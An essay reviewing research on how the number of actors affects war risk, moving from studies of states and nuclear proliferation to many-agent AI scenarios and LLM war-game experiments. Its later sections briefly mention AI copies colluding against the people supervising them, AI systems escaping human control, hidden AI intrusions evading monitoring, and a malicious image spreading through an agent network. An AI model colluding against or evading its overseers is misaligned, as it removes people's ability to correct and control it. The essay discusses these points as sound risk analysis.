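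Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich tried to correct for this in the late 1970s by counting only clusters that included a major power, plus any major powers outside a cluster. According to Wayman, they found support for the view that the number of independent actors alone may not matter much. Wayman suspects that even their measure grew with the number of minor powers. If so, it should have been biased towards finding an effect in a century when the number of states and the scale of war both increased, which makes the weak result more convincing.

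### Power and alliances as separate dimensions

Wayman argues that the early debate mixed up two kinds of bipolarity. A system is bipolar in power if two states are far stronger than the rest, and bipolar in alignment if most states belong to one of two hostile blocs. Europe went through all four combinations in about fifty years:

| Period | Power | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| After the First World War, before Hitler | Several strong states | Several groupings |
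| Second World War | Several strong states | Two blocs |
| Early 1950s | Two superpowers | Two blocs |
| Early 1970s | Two superpowers | Several groupings, as the blocs loosened |

On this view, Waltz, Deutsch and Singer could all be right, because Waltz was mainly describing the advantages of having two dominant states, while Deutsch and Singer were describing the advantages of flexible alignments. Wayman expected bipolar power to make wars smaller because a superpower can let a reckless ally fail. When leading states depend on their allies, the allies' minor quarrels can draw them in. Before the Peloponnesian War, Athens could not let Corinth capture Corcyra's navy, and Sparta could not do without Corinth's wealth, so a dispute between Corcyra and Corinth became a war between Athens and Sparta.

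Wayman tested these ideas on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, measuring the system every five years, with a few adjustments around the world wars. The measure of power is the share of the major powers' combined capabilities held by the top two. The measure of war is the number of nation-months fought in the next five years, so two states fighting for a year add 24 nation-months.

Power was multipolar, with the top two holding half or less, for 34 per cent of the period. The major powers began 27 per cent of their interstate wars in those years, slightly but not significantly fewer than expected by chance. Three-quarters of these wars were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of the wars under bipolar power. Large wars therefore began about twice as often per year when power was multipolar, although wars of all sizes began somewhat less often. The relationship weakens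 if Wayman draws the line between the categories elsewhere, which is a reason for caution because the result depends so heavily on two world wars.

The evidence on alignment differs by century. In the twentieth, a shift towards more blocs and unattached powers was associated with a fall in the amount of war (the correlation between the two changes was −0.56). In the nineteenth, such a shift came before more war. Wayman suggests that when hostility rose in the nineteenth century, governments left their alliances to keep their options open, so the breakup of alliances preceded wars but did not cause them. This explanation is plausible, but Wayman proposed it after finding the result and had no measure of hostility to test it.

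The two kinds of polarity were almost uncorrelated over the whole period (0.01). A study that uses one label for both could therefore get nearly any result, depending on which years it classifies as bipolar.

### Why the studies disagree

Several of these disagreements are about different outcomes. Richard Rosecrance and Haas thought multipolarity would bring more wars, though Rosecrance said these might be less significant. Wayman found slightly fewer but much larger wars under multipolarity. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, describes a steady fall in the frequency of wars between great powers over five centuries and a steady rise in the severity of war. Researchers who measure frequency will therefore report the opposite trend from those who measure severity, even when they study the same history.

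Nation-months of war combine frequency and severity. Ten states fighting for four years produce 480 nation-months, as many as twenty wars in which two states fight for a year. A correlation between polarity and nation-months in the twentieth century thus largely reflects what the great powers were like before the world wars began in 1914 and 1939. The counting argument predicts how often wars start, and the correlation is weak evidence about that.

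"Stability" is ambiguous too. Deutsch and Singer call a system stable if no state becomes dominant, most states survive and large-scale war doesn't occur. These conditions can conflict, because states sometimes fight a large war to stop one of them from becoming dominant. Deutsch and Singer also concluded that multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves, although more slowly than tight bipolar ones. They cite as evidence the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to ten in 1527.

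Even a simple index of polarity can depend on the number of major powers. Wayman's index of alignment is the number of blocs and unattached powers divided by the number of major powers. *Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System* (Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha 2014) gives the example of 1950, when five great powers formed two groups and the index was 2/5, or 0.4. With four powers in two groups the index would be 0.5, and with eight it would be 0.25, although all three systems are perfectly bipolar. The political scientist William Moul corrected this by dividing the index by its lowest possible value in each year, so that two opposing groups always score 1. Researchers who use the uncorrected index may therefore mistake an effect of the number of powers for an effect of alliances.

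Researchers also disagree about which kind of power counts. Levy notes that balance-of-power theorists usually mean armies on the European continent, while theorists who think a dominant state keeps the peace usually look at finance, trade and naval power across the world. Britain in the nineteenth century was dominant in global finance, trade and naval power, but its army did not dominate Europe. Both theories could be right, since Europe may have been safest when no state had a dominant army, and the wider world may have been safest when one state had a dominant navy. Levy thinks the most dangerous combination is global power becoming more dispersed while power in Europe becomes more concentrated, as happened before both world wars.

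The largest difficulty is that the number of major powers varied little, staying between four and eight from 1816 to 2007. Four powers form 6 pairs and eight form 28, so the counting argument predicts nearly five times as many wars between major powers when there are eight as when there are four. But the Correlates of War list has eight major powers only from 1898, when the United States was added, until the last years of the First World War. It has four only in the late 1940s, after the Second World War had removed Germany, Italy and Japan. A plot of war against the number of powers would show a strong effect mainly because the highest number came just before one world war and the lowest just after another.

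War helped to produce this pattern, as it did for states in general, because great powers usually leave the list through defeat. The First World War broke up Austria-Hungary and suspended the great-power status of Germany and Russia. Wayman measures the number of powers before each war, which avoids counting those losses as a cause of that war. But this doesn't add variation, and a single period with eight powers is not enough to show how eight powers usually behave.

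There were five major powers in both 1816 and 1965, but relations between them also changed a great deal. In the years after the Congress of Vienna, all five consulted regularly and belonged to an alliance that was not aimed at any of them. In the 1950s and 1960s they were in rival camps, and the Chinese government in Beijing had no seat at the United Nations. From 1816 to 2007, peace seems to have depended on the combination of concentrated power and cooperation among the major powers. A world in which one power is far stronger than the others may still be dangerous if the powers have no means of settling disputes.

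### One dominant power, or three

When there is only one dominant power, war between dominant powers is impossible by definition, but that power can still fight other states. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) use a record of American interventions abroad since 1776 to compare the Cold War with the period after 1990. They find that American interventions became more frequent after the Soviet Union collapsed.

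That finding concerns one country's behaviour, and many interventions are not interstate wars. The finding is compatible with the sharp fall in Braumoeller's rate of clashes per relevant pair at the end of the Cold War. The United States may have intervened more because no other power would stop it, while other states fought less, perhaps because they no longer had a superpower to arm them. By the counting argument, having one fewer great power should reduce the opportunities for war. But the United States could already reach almost every country before 1990, and the end of the Cold War made it less risky to use that ability.

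*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024) argues that systems of three great powers are the most warlike and that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. This fits Gallop's finding that three states can fail to find a bargain even when they have complete information. If Motin is right, no scaling exponent describes how the risk of war varies with the number of great powers, because the risk rises from two powers to three and then falls.

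Many people now count the United States, China and Russia as three great powers, so the claim about three-power systems matters. But Motin acknowledges that the modern era has no earlier example of such a system and that clear cases in history are rare. The states in those cases also had different weapons and no nuclear deterrent. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the outcomes were due to there being three great powers.

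### A model of nuclear proliferation

Deutsch and Singer thought that a gradual move to more powers could gain time, provided the world slowed or controlled the spread of nuclear weapons. In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) assume that a conflict between two states may become nuclear if only one of them has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because both fear retaliation. On these assumptions, as more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

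The shape of this curve follows from counting pairs. If k of n states have nuclear weapons, the number of mixed pairs, with one armed state and one unarmed, is

mixed pairs = k(n − k)

The number of mixed pairs, in which only one state has nuclear weapons, is zero when no state is armed and when all are, and highest when half are. The table applies this count to 192 states. The last column drops the assumption that two armed states never use nuclear weapons against each other, and gives such pairs a hundredth of the risk of a mixed pair.

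| Nuclear-armed states | Mixed pairs | Pairs with both armed | Relative risk if armed pairs carry a hundredth of the mixed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 0 | 191 |
| 9 | 1,647 | 36 | 1,647 |
| 96 | 9,216 | 4,560 | 9,262 |
| 192 | 0 | 18,336 | 183 |

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. If all mixed pairs were equally dangerous, each additional state that acquired them would raise the risk until about half of all states had them. If every state had them, a small remaining risk in each pair would still add up to about the same total risk as with a single nuclear power. Every nuclear war also counts equally in this column, although a war in which both sides fire would probably kill far more people than one in which only one side can.

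The case for selective proliferation depends on some mixed pairs being much more dangerous than others. If a tenth state acquires nuclear weapons, its nine pairs with the existing nuclear states are no longer mixed, but its 182 pairs with unarmed states become mixed. The total risk falls only if the nine pairs were on average more than twenty times as dangerous as the 182. That could easily be true for a state with a hostile nuclear neighbour and few other enemies, since most of the 182 unarmed states would be out of its reach or have nothing to fight it about. It probably isn't true for a state with several unarmed rivals nearby.

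Bueno de Mesquita and Riker accept that proliferation is dangerous but think that nuclear inequality between states may be more so. Their calculation covers only conflicts between two states. It leaves out accidents, theft and unauthorised launches, which could become more likely with each new arsenal, whoever the owner's rivals are. It also omits the transition, when a new nuclear state may have too few weapons to survive a first strike and its enemies have a reason to attack before it has more. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the year before the article appeared.

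The model also concerns whether a conflict becomes nuclear, not how often conflicts occur. Nuclear weapons could make nuclear war rarer and ordinary war more common. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) traces this idea to the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart in 1956 and to later work by Glenn Snyder. Once both sides can retaliate after any nuclear attack, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war, so both may feel safer fighting with ordinary weapons. During the Cold War, American strategists feared that this would encourage the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe. Many wanted to tie an invasion more closely to the threat of nuclear war, which in effect meant making the nuclear balance less stable.

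### What happened between nuclear-armed states

The great powers have fought each other much less since 1945 than before. Levy puts the average over five centuries at one great-power war per decade. If wars broke out at random at that rate, the chance of eighty years without one would be about one in 3,000. But Levy counts only three in the twentieth century, and arguably none since the Second World War. At a rate of three per century, the chance rises to about one in eleven. That rate is somewhat too low as a baseline, because the century includes much of the long peace itself. Still, wars between great powers had been getting rarer for centuries before nuclear weapons existed, so nuclear deterrence cannot explain the whole difference.

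Studies of individual pairs seem to offer a more direct test. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, and that war was less likely when both did. This would support the distinction in Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model between pairs with one nuclear-armed state and pairs with two, although the model is about wars becoming nuclear and these disputes and wars were conventional.

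Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, repeated the analysis with methods they considered more appropriate. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other, an absurd figure that resulted partly from a computational error. Bell and Miller found no significant reduction. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict, but no more war. They think that states expand their interests once they acquire nuclear weapons, and so come into conflict with more countries.

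There are too few nuclear-armed pairs for a finding of "no significant reduction" to show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Today's nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs. Even if all nine had been armed since 1950, these pairs would have produced only about 2,700 dyad-years by 2025. At Jackson and Nei's average rate since 1960, 0.00005 wars per pair per year, the expected number of wars would be 0.135. If these pairs would have been ten times as likely to fight as the average pair without nuclear weapons, the expected number without them would be 1.35. India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999, the year after both tested nuclear weapons. One war is too little evidence for any statistical method to distinguish a strong deterrent effect from none.

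Mixed pairs provide more evidence, but it is harder to interpret. States with nuclear weapons tend to have large armies and rivals in many places, so they would have more disputes than other states even without the weapons. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, argues that Bell and Miller's result depends on including every pair of states in the world and on treating them as more alike than they are. With methods that allow for these differences, the evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive is weaker, but nuclear-armed states are reliably less likely to be the target of a dispute.

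At least four of the eight interstate conflicts that Uppsala University recorded in 2025 involved a nuclear-armed state, although such states belong to only about 9 per cent of all pairs. Russia and Israel fought opponents without nuclear weapons, while India and Pakistan, which both have them, fought each other. The high share may mean that nuclear weapons embolden their owners, but governments with dangerous enemies are also more likely to build them. None of these conflicts became nuclear. The only use of nuclear weapons in war was by the United States against Japan in 1945, when no other state had them. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's assumption, but in the eighty years since, pairs with only one nuclear-armed state have fought many wars without any nuclear use. The risk that such a conflict becomes nuclear must therefore be small, or something other than fear of retaliation has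 restrained the nuclear-armed side.

Nuclear-armed states may also fight each other in ways that the usual data miss. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies reached mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. They add a measure of it and find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in it. Two nuclear powers that arm opposite sides in another country's civil war may never be counted in interstate war data as a pair at war, however many people die. If nuclear weapons move fighting between the great powers into other countries, a falling rate of war per pair of great powers partly reflects a change in who does the fighting.

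## What the evidence implies for many AI actors

Software is easy to copy, so the number of capable AI actors could grow much faster than the number of states ever did. Under the counting argument, the number of conflicts between them would grow faster still. Nobody seems to have published an explicit version of this argument that multiplies a risk for each pair of AI actors by the number of pairs. Several writers argue that more actors mean more danger, but mostly for other reasons.

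### From five actors to a hundred

Suppose five AI actors fight 0.01 wars a year on average, or one a century. They make ten pairs, so each pair has a risk of 0.001 a year. The table shows what happens with 100 actors, which make 4,950 pairs, under three rules. The last column assumes that wars break out independently.

| Rule | Expected wars a year | Average time between wars | Chance of at least one war in a year |
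|---|---|---|---|
| Wars grow with the number of pairs | 4.95 | 74 days | 99% |
| Wars grow with the number of actors | 0.20 | 5 years | 18% |
| The number of actors has no effect | 0.01 | 100 years | 1% |

The starting figure of 0.01 is invented, but the choice of rule changes the result more than any plausible error in that figure would. The first rule gives 495 times as many wars as the third.

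The history of states partly supports more than one rule. The rate of interstate wars stayed about the same while the number of states grew, which fits the third rule. Harrison and Wolf's exponent of 1.6 for disputes would give 1.2 conflicts a year among 100 actors, which is between the first rule and the second. The best guide for AI depends on how far the four assumptions behind the counting argument hold for software.

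### Who says that more actors mean more danger

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems that should compete may collude. Hammond and colleagues expect that as AI systems take over roles from people, networks will become larger, because software is easy to copy, and denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many others. A denser network has more pairs in contact, so their reasoning is close to the counting argument, but they give no rate of conflict.

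Hammond and colleagues also cite research on simple learning agents in which chaotic behaviour becomes the norm as the number of agents increases. Chaos here means that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. That makes a group hard to predict, but not necessarily violent. They know of no such chaos in frontier AI systems, but suggest that regulators might need to limit how many agents interact in the most important systems, perhaps with something like a congestion charge.

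*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives reasons to expect many actors even if one developer starts out alone, because other people will want a share in controlling a powerful system and other institutions will try to reproduce what it can do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that many misaligned systems of similar ability, competing and cooperating with one another, could disempower humanity just as a single dominant system could. If so, the number of wars between AI systems would be a poor measure of the danger to people, because people could lose just as much from a peaceful arrangement among AI systems that excluded them.

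States equipped with AI are a different case, because their number need not change. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether smaller conflicts make a great-power war more likely. They multiply the rate of smaller conflicts by the chances that great powers become involved on opposite sides, that the conflict then escalates, and that attempts to calm it fail. In this formula, doubling the number of smaller conflicts doubles the risk of a great-power war. How the risk grows with the number of armed actors therefore depends on how the number of smaller conflicts grows, which the formula does not specify. They also say that researchers should assess these chances for particular pairs or groups of countries, because the chances differ so much between them. They describe their own judgments as covering only the direction of each effect, not its size.

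### When one reckless actor is enough

Much of the concern about proliferation is over what a single actor might do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the spread of powerful AI gives terrorists and rogue states the means to cause a catastrophe. The spread also increases the number of actors who can develop frontier AI, which makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange.

If each actor independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 5 per cent with five actors and 63 per cent with a hundred. The expected number of catastrophes grows twentyfold, in proportion to the number of actors, even if no two of them ever fight. The chance of achieving a pause that every developer must join falls by an even larger factor. If each developer independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of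 them agree is 77 per cent with five developers and 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

Competition can also make each developer more reckless. In a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, teams race for a prize. A team that skips safety work develops AI *s* times as fast, but has a probability *r* of a disaster that costs it everything. An unsafe team always finishes ahead of a safe one, so a safe team gets a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too. Han and colleagues find that when two teams run a short race and tend to imitate whoever does better, safe behaviour spreads if

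r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 comes from assuming that a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team then gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team that avoids disaster gets the whole prize or half of it, which is three times as much on average, and gets it s times as quickly. If it doesn't avoid disaster, it gets nothing. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, safety spreads only if the risk of disaster exceeds 78 per cent.

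With five teams, the threshold rises to 94 per cent if every number of unsafe rivals from none to four is equally likely. Yet five safe teams would do better than five unsafe ones at any risk above 33 per cent, the same figure as for two teams. More competitors therefore widen the range of risks at which unsafe behaviour prevails even though all the teams would gain from being careful.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes another race model, which it attributes to Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, the chance of disaster depends only on how much safety the winner has given up, so rivals again affect the risk by changing the winner's incentives.

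If the danger comes from single actors, governments could reduce it by inspecting or licensing each developer. That may not be enough if the danger comes from pairs, because two careful, licensed developers could still go to war with each other.

### What counts as one actor

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's AI and send out a group of cheaper agents. One of these systems connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could count as eighteen actors, which make 153 pairs, or as one actor, which makes none.

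Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should use goals to decide whether AI systems count as one agent or several. They compare AI systems to identical twins. If each twin cares only about her own success, punishing one does nothing to deter the other, so they are two agents. If each is equally happy when either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one.

Counting actors by their goals avoids some absurd results. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents. If each sub-agent counted as an actor, the risk per pair in the worked example would imply almost five wars a year within a swarm of that size. Counting by goals makes the swarm one actor, because its sub-agents are all carrying out the same user's request. But two copies of one model are two actors if one negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller.

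Goals, however, are harder to observe than borders and can change when a new user gives an instruction. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes similar difficulties in counting AI individuals that people can clone or fork. Tying each individual to a piece of hardware doesn't solve the problem, because the same hardware can run several models. Measuring the total amount of computation avoids the question of identity but gives no number of actors from which to calculate pairs.

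The expected number of wars also depends on how long each actor exists. A hundred agents that exist for one hour provide 4,950 pair-hours, or a little over half of one pair-year. At a risk of 0.001 per pair per year, the expected number of wars among them is 0.0006, even if they all have different goals. A yearly risk is convenient for states, which usually last for decades, but a risk per interaction might make more sense for software that can do a great deal in an hour.

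Arbel and colleagues propose a legal answer, the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. An A-corp would hold money and computing power in its own name. Its AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might divert its resources. If this worked, a public register would give a usable count of AI actors, just as rules about population and diplomatic missions give a count of states. The register would still miss any system that operated outside the law.

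### Reach without borders

Geography limits how many pairs of states can fight, but it doesn't limit software in this way. Two AI systems with internet access can reach each other wherever their computers are, and a new system doesn't push older ones further apart.

For states equipped with AI, a change in how many other states each can reach could matter more than a change in the number of states. Among 192 states, only about 8 per cent of pairs are neighbours or include a major power. If drones and cyberattacks let every state reach every other, the number of pairs able to fight would rise about twelvefold, even if the number of states stayed the same. Cheap technology can also extend the reach of groups that are not states. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although they attribute what the cartels have learned so far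 to human skill rather than AI.

But an agent that can send a message to another system may have neither the means nor a reason to harm it. An agent that plans hospital shifts and one that trades bonds may share a network though neither has anything the other could use. An attacker also needs a password or a flaw in the target's defences. If each agent has serious dealings with only ten others, a hundred agents form 500 such pairs, and the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of agents.

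Trouble can spread throughout a large network of AI agents even if each agent has only a few direct contacts. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one malicious image corrupted a simulated network of up to a million agents during their ordinary exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of corrupted agents doubled at each step, twenty steps would be enough to reach a million.

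### Equals, leaders and copies

Copies of the same model have the same abilities, so a world of copied systems could contain many near-equal pairs. The research on states doesn't settle whether that would be dangerous. Copying also divides resources, so the total capacity for harm need not rise. If a company runs a hundred agents on the computers that used to run ten, each has a tenth as much computing power as before.

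One system might instead be far ahead of the rest. An online draft, *the polarity problem draft*, models whether the future will have one dominant AI or several. The outcome depends on how long an attack takes to develop, how long a defence takes, and how far the defender lags behind. Suppose an attack takes ten days and a defence six. A defender who starts three days late is ready on day nine and survives. One who starts five days late is ready on day eleven and loses, so a two-day difference could decide whether several actors remain.

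Many AI systems run on a few underlying models, so their failures may not be independent. The 63 per cent chance of a catastrophe among a hundred actors applies if each can fail separately. If they all run on one model and fail only because of a flaw they share, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but all hundred fail at once. With ten models and ten actors on each, the chance is 10 per cent. Shared models can therefore make disasters rarer but larger, as large coalitions of states can, and a long period without a disaster is then weak evidence of safety.

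The American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a possible precedent. About a trillion dollars of value disappeared in fifteen minutes, while trading algorithms reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Hammond and colleagues note that the algorithms made the crash worse, though later research has not found that they started it. They think such problems could grow if a handful of AI models make decisions for a huge number of apparently different agents.

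Similarity might also prevent conflict. An agent facing a copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so if it holds back, the other probably will too. Hammond and colleagues discuss this idea, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. It could sharply reduce the risk of conflict between copies that recognise each other. But the same reasoning could help copies collude against the people meant to supervise them.

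### Attention and monitoring

A government has to divide its attention among its rivals, but an AI actor could assign a separate copy of itself to each rival. Computing power, which it can buy, would then be the main limit on its attention. It is as unclear for AI actors as it is for states whether more attention to rivals would make war more likely.

More actors make monitoring harder. The online essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* points out that nobody can miss a nuclear explosion in a populated area, while an advanced AI might sit undetected in a radar or communications system. Because an intruder may break in long before it acts, a government cannot be sure how good its defences are. In Powell's bargaining model, uncertainty about an opponent's costs leads to war, and hidden capabilities would add uncertainty about the opponent's strength. Each new actor adds some of this uncertainty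 to every pair it joins.

The number of inspections, however, need not grow with the number of pairs. A hundred actors that all checked one another would need 4,950 two-way arrangements, but a central inspector they all trusted would need only a hundred. The risk per pair among many AI actors may therefore depend a good deal on whether such an inspector exists.

### Experiments with simulated crises

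Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether the number of actors affects how often war occurs. Two or three copies of the same language model played a game in which each could attack or do nothing in every round. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The best outcome for an agent was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. War broke out in 65 per cent of games with two agents and 81 per cent of games with three.

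If war has probability p with two agents and pairs are independent, its probability with three agents should be 1 − (1 − p)³, because three agents form three pairs. If war instead depends on whether any single agent decides to attack, the probability should be 1 − (1 − p)^1.5, because there are one and a half times as many agents. The table applies both formulas to each of the four models, which played twenty games with two agents and twenty with three.

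| Model | War with two agents | Three agents, counting pairs | Three agents, counting single agents | Three agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | Almost 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The first two models already went to war so often with two agents that the rate could hardly rise. GPT-5 Mini's 19 wars in 20 games fit either formula. Sonnet seems to fit neither, since under both a risk of zero stays at zero however many agents there are. It may have become more suspicious in a group of three, but twenty games are too few to show that its risk with two agents was zero. If the true risk were 10 per cent, there would be no war in twenty games about one time in eight, and counting pairs would predict a risk of 27 per cent for three agents.

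The game is also a poor model of war. Attacks have no specific target, so when there are three agents, two can't fight while the third stays at peace. The game ends after an attack, so nobody can retaliate later. In a single round, attacking leaves an agent better off whatever the others do, whereas real wars usually leave both sides worse off than a deal would have. Of the 52 wars between two agents, 51 began in the first round, so agents that didn't attack at once hardly ever did. The instructions also didn't tell the agents that their opponents were copies, so the results are weak evidence about whether copies that knew this would cooperate.

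Two other versions of the game had only two agents. In one, the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, and every game ended in war. In the other, they could exchange public messages, and the share of games ending in war fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent. These rule changes moved the war rate by more than adding a third agent did.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found an even larger effect of circumstances. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 64, 86 and 79 per cent of their games respectively. None ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline but in every game with one, a sixfold rise. Under pair counting, the number of actors would have to increase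 from two to four to raise the expected number of wars sixfold. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not account for the whole difference.

Simulations with more than two states have kept the number of states fixed. Each simulation in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) has six states, all run by one model, and lasts fourteen turns. Hammond and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rivera and colleagues with eight states, in which all five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. Six states make 15 pairs and eight make 28, but the two studies used different models and instructions, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the number of states.

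### Experiments with larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups in games about sharing costs and resources. They asked three models to write strategies, some meant to serve the group and others the individual player. In one experiment, 512 simulated users played repeatedly in random groups and tended to copy whoever earned more. The table shows the average total reward, scaled so that 0 per cent is the lowest possible and 100 per cent the highest.

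| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster that needs half the group to pay | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that can run out | 91% | 15% |

These declines are steep, but part of the first comes from the rules of the game. Each player can keep one unit or put it into a fund, which doubles and is then shared equally. A contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. A player therefore gains more from selfishness in the larger group, whatever the players are like. Willis and colleagues also point to the composition of groups. If half of all users have cooperative strategies, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators and do very well, which encourages others to imitate them. A group of 64 cooperators would almost never form by chance.

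The number of agents in the world and the number in each interaction can have opposite effects. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), AI agents at each table contribute towards preventing a shared loss. When the whole population is one table and users keep the agents that earn most, the agent that contributes least wins and the group prevents the loss less often. In a larger population that mixes at random, the agent that pays exactly its fair share does best, as long as the risk of loss is moderate or high. This is probably because free riders earn more than others at their own table but reduce that table's earnings relative to other tables. For states, the corresponding difference is between adding countries on distant continents and adding neighbours.

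Large groups have trouble coordinating even when nobody wants to cheat. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares people and language models in a guessing game in which players learn only how the group as a whole is doing. Both did worse in larger groups, and the models' performance often dropped more. Some people, but no AI agents, kept the same guess for a whole game. More people did this in larger groups, which left fewer players who had to adjust to one another.

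Apparent agreement among agents can reflect mutual distrust. *CollabSim* (2026) measured how closely agents' understanding of a task matched. As groups grew, the match got worse in a task that required agents to trade parts. It got better in an investment task, but only because more of the agents concluded that they should invest privately to avoid being exploited.

None of these experiments is about war, and in most of them the agents cannot attack, threaten or form alliances. Realistic totals would also not be enough to make a simulation of war trustworthy. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of AI agents could match the overall level of cooperation among people while responding differently than people do to their neighbours' actions. A simulation might likewise produce the historical number of wars for the wrong reasons, and then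 give wrong results when the number of states was changed.

A better test of the counting argument would let each agent choose whom to attack, let the others retaliate, and vary the number of agents separately from the number each can reach. Researchers could easily run this test thousands of times in software, which they can't do with states. The test would measure how particular models behave under particular instructions, so researchers would have to repeat it for each new generation of models.

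### How far states are a guide

Some findings about states should also hold for AI systems because they don't depend on anything specific to states. Two AI systems, like two governments, could fail to reach a bargain because one doesn't know how much the other would lose by fighting, or because nobody can enforce their promises. The statistical warnings also apply. Anyone who records clashes among AI systems will have to decide what counts as an actor, and whether to count a clash among fifty of them as one event or as hundreds of clashes between pairs.

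The rates are much less likely to carry over. The steady number of interstate wars since 1816 came from a world where most states could not reach each other and the number of states rose only about eightfold. The number of AI actors could increase a thousandfold within a few years. Programs may also be able to do things that governments cannot, such as proving what they will do by letting others read their code. Hammond and colleagues see promise in this but describe most of the results so far as theoretical. They also warn that the ability to make binding commitments would make threats more credible.

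Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for some agents without being worse for others. This includes lawsuits and overfishing as well as war. By that standard, conflicts among AI systems may already be very common. The number of conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths could follow a completely different trend, just as the number of wars between states followed a different trend from the number of disputes.

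Unlike most AI actors, states also have no government above them. A hundred AI companies in one country are subject to the same courts and police, so two that disagree over a contract can settle it without force. The history of interstate war is more relevant to AI systems that governments use against each other, and to any that escape human control.
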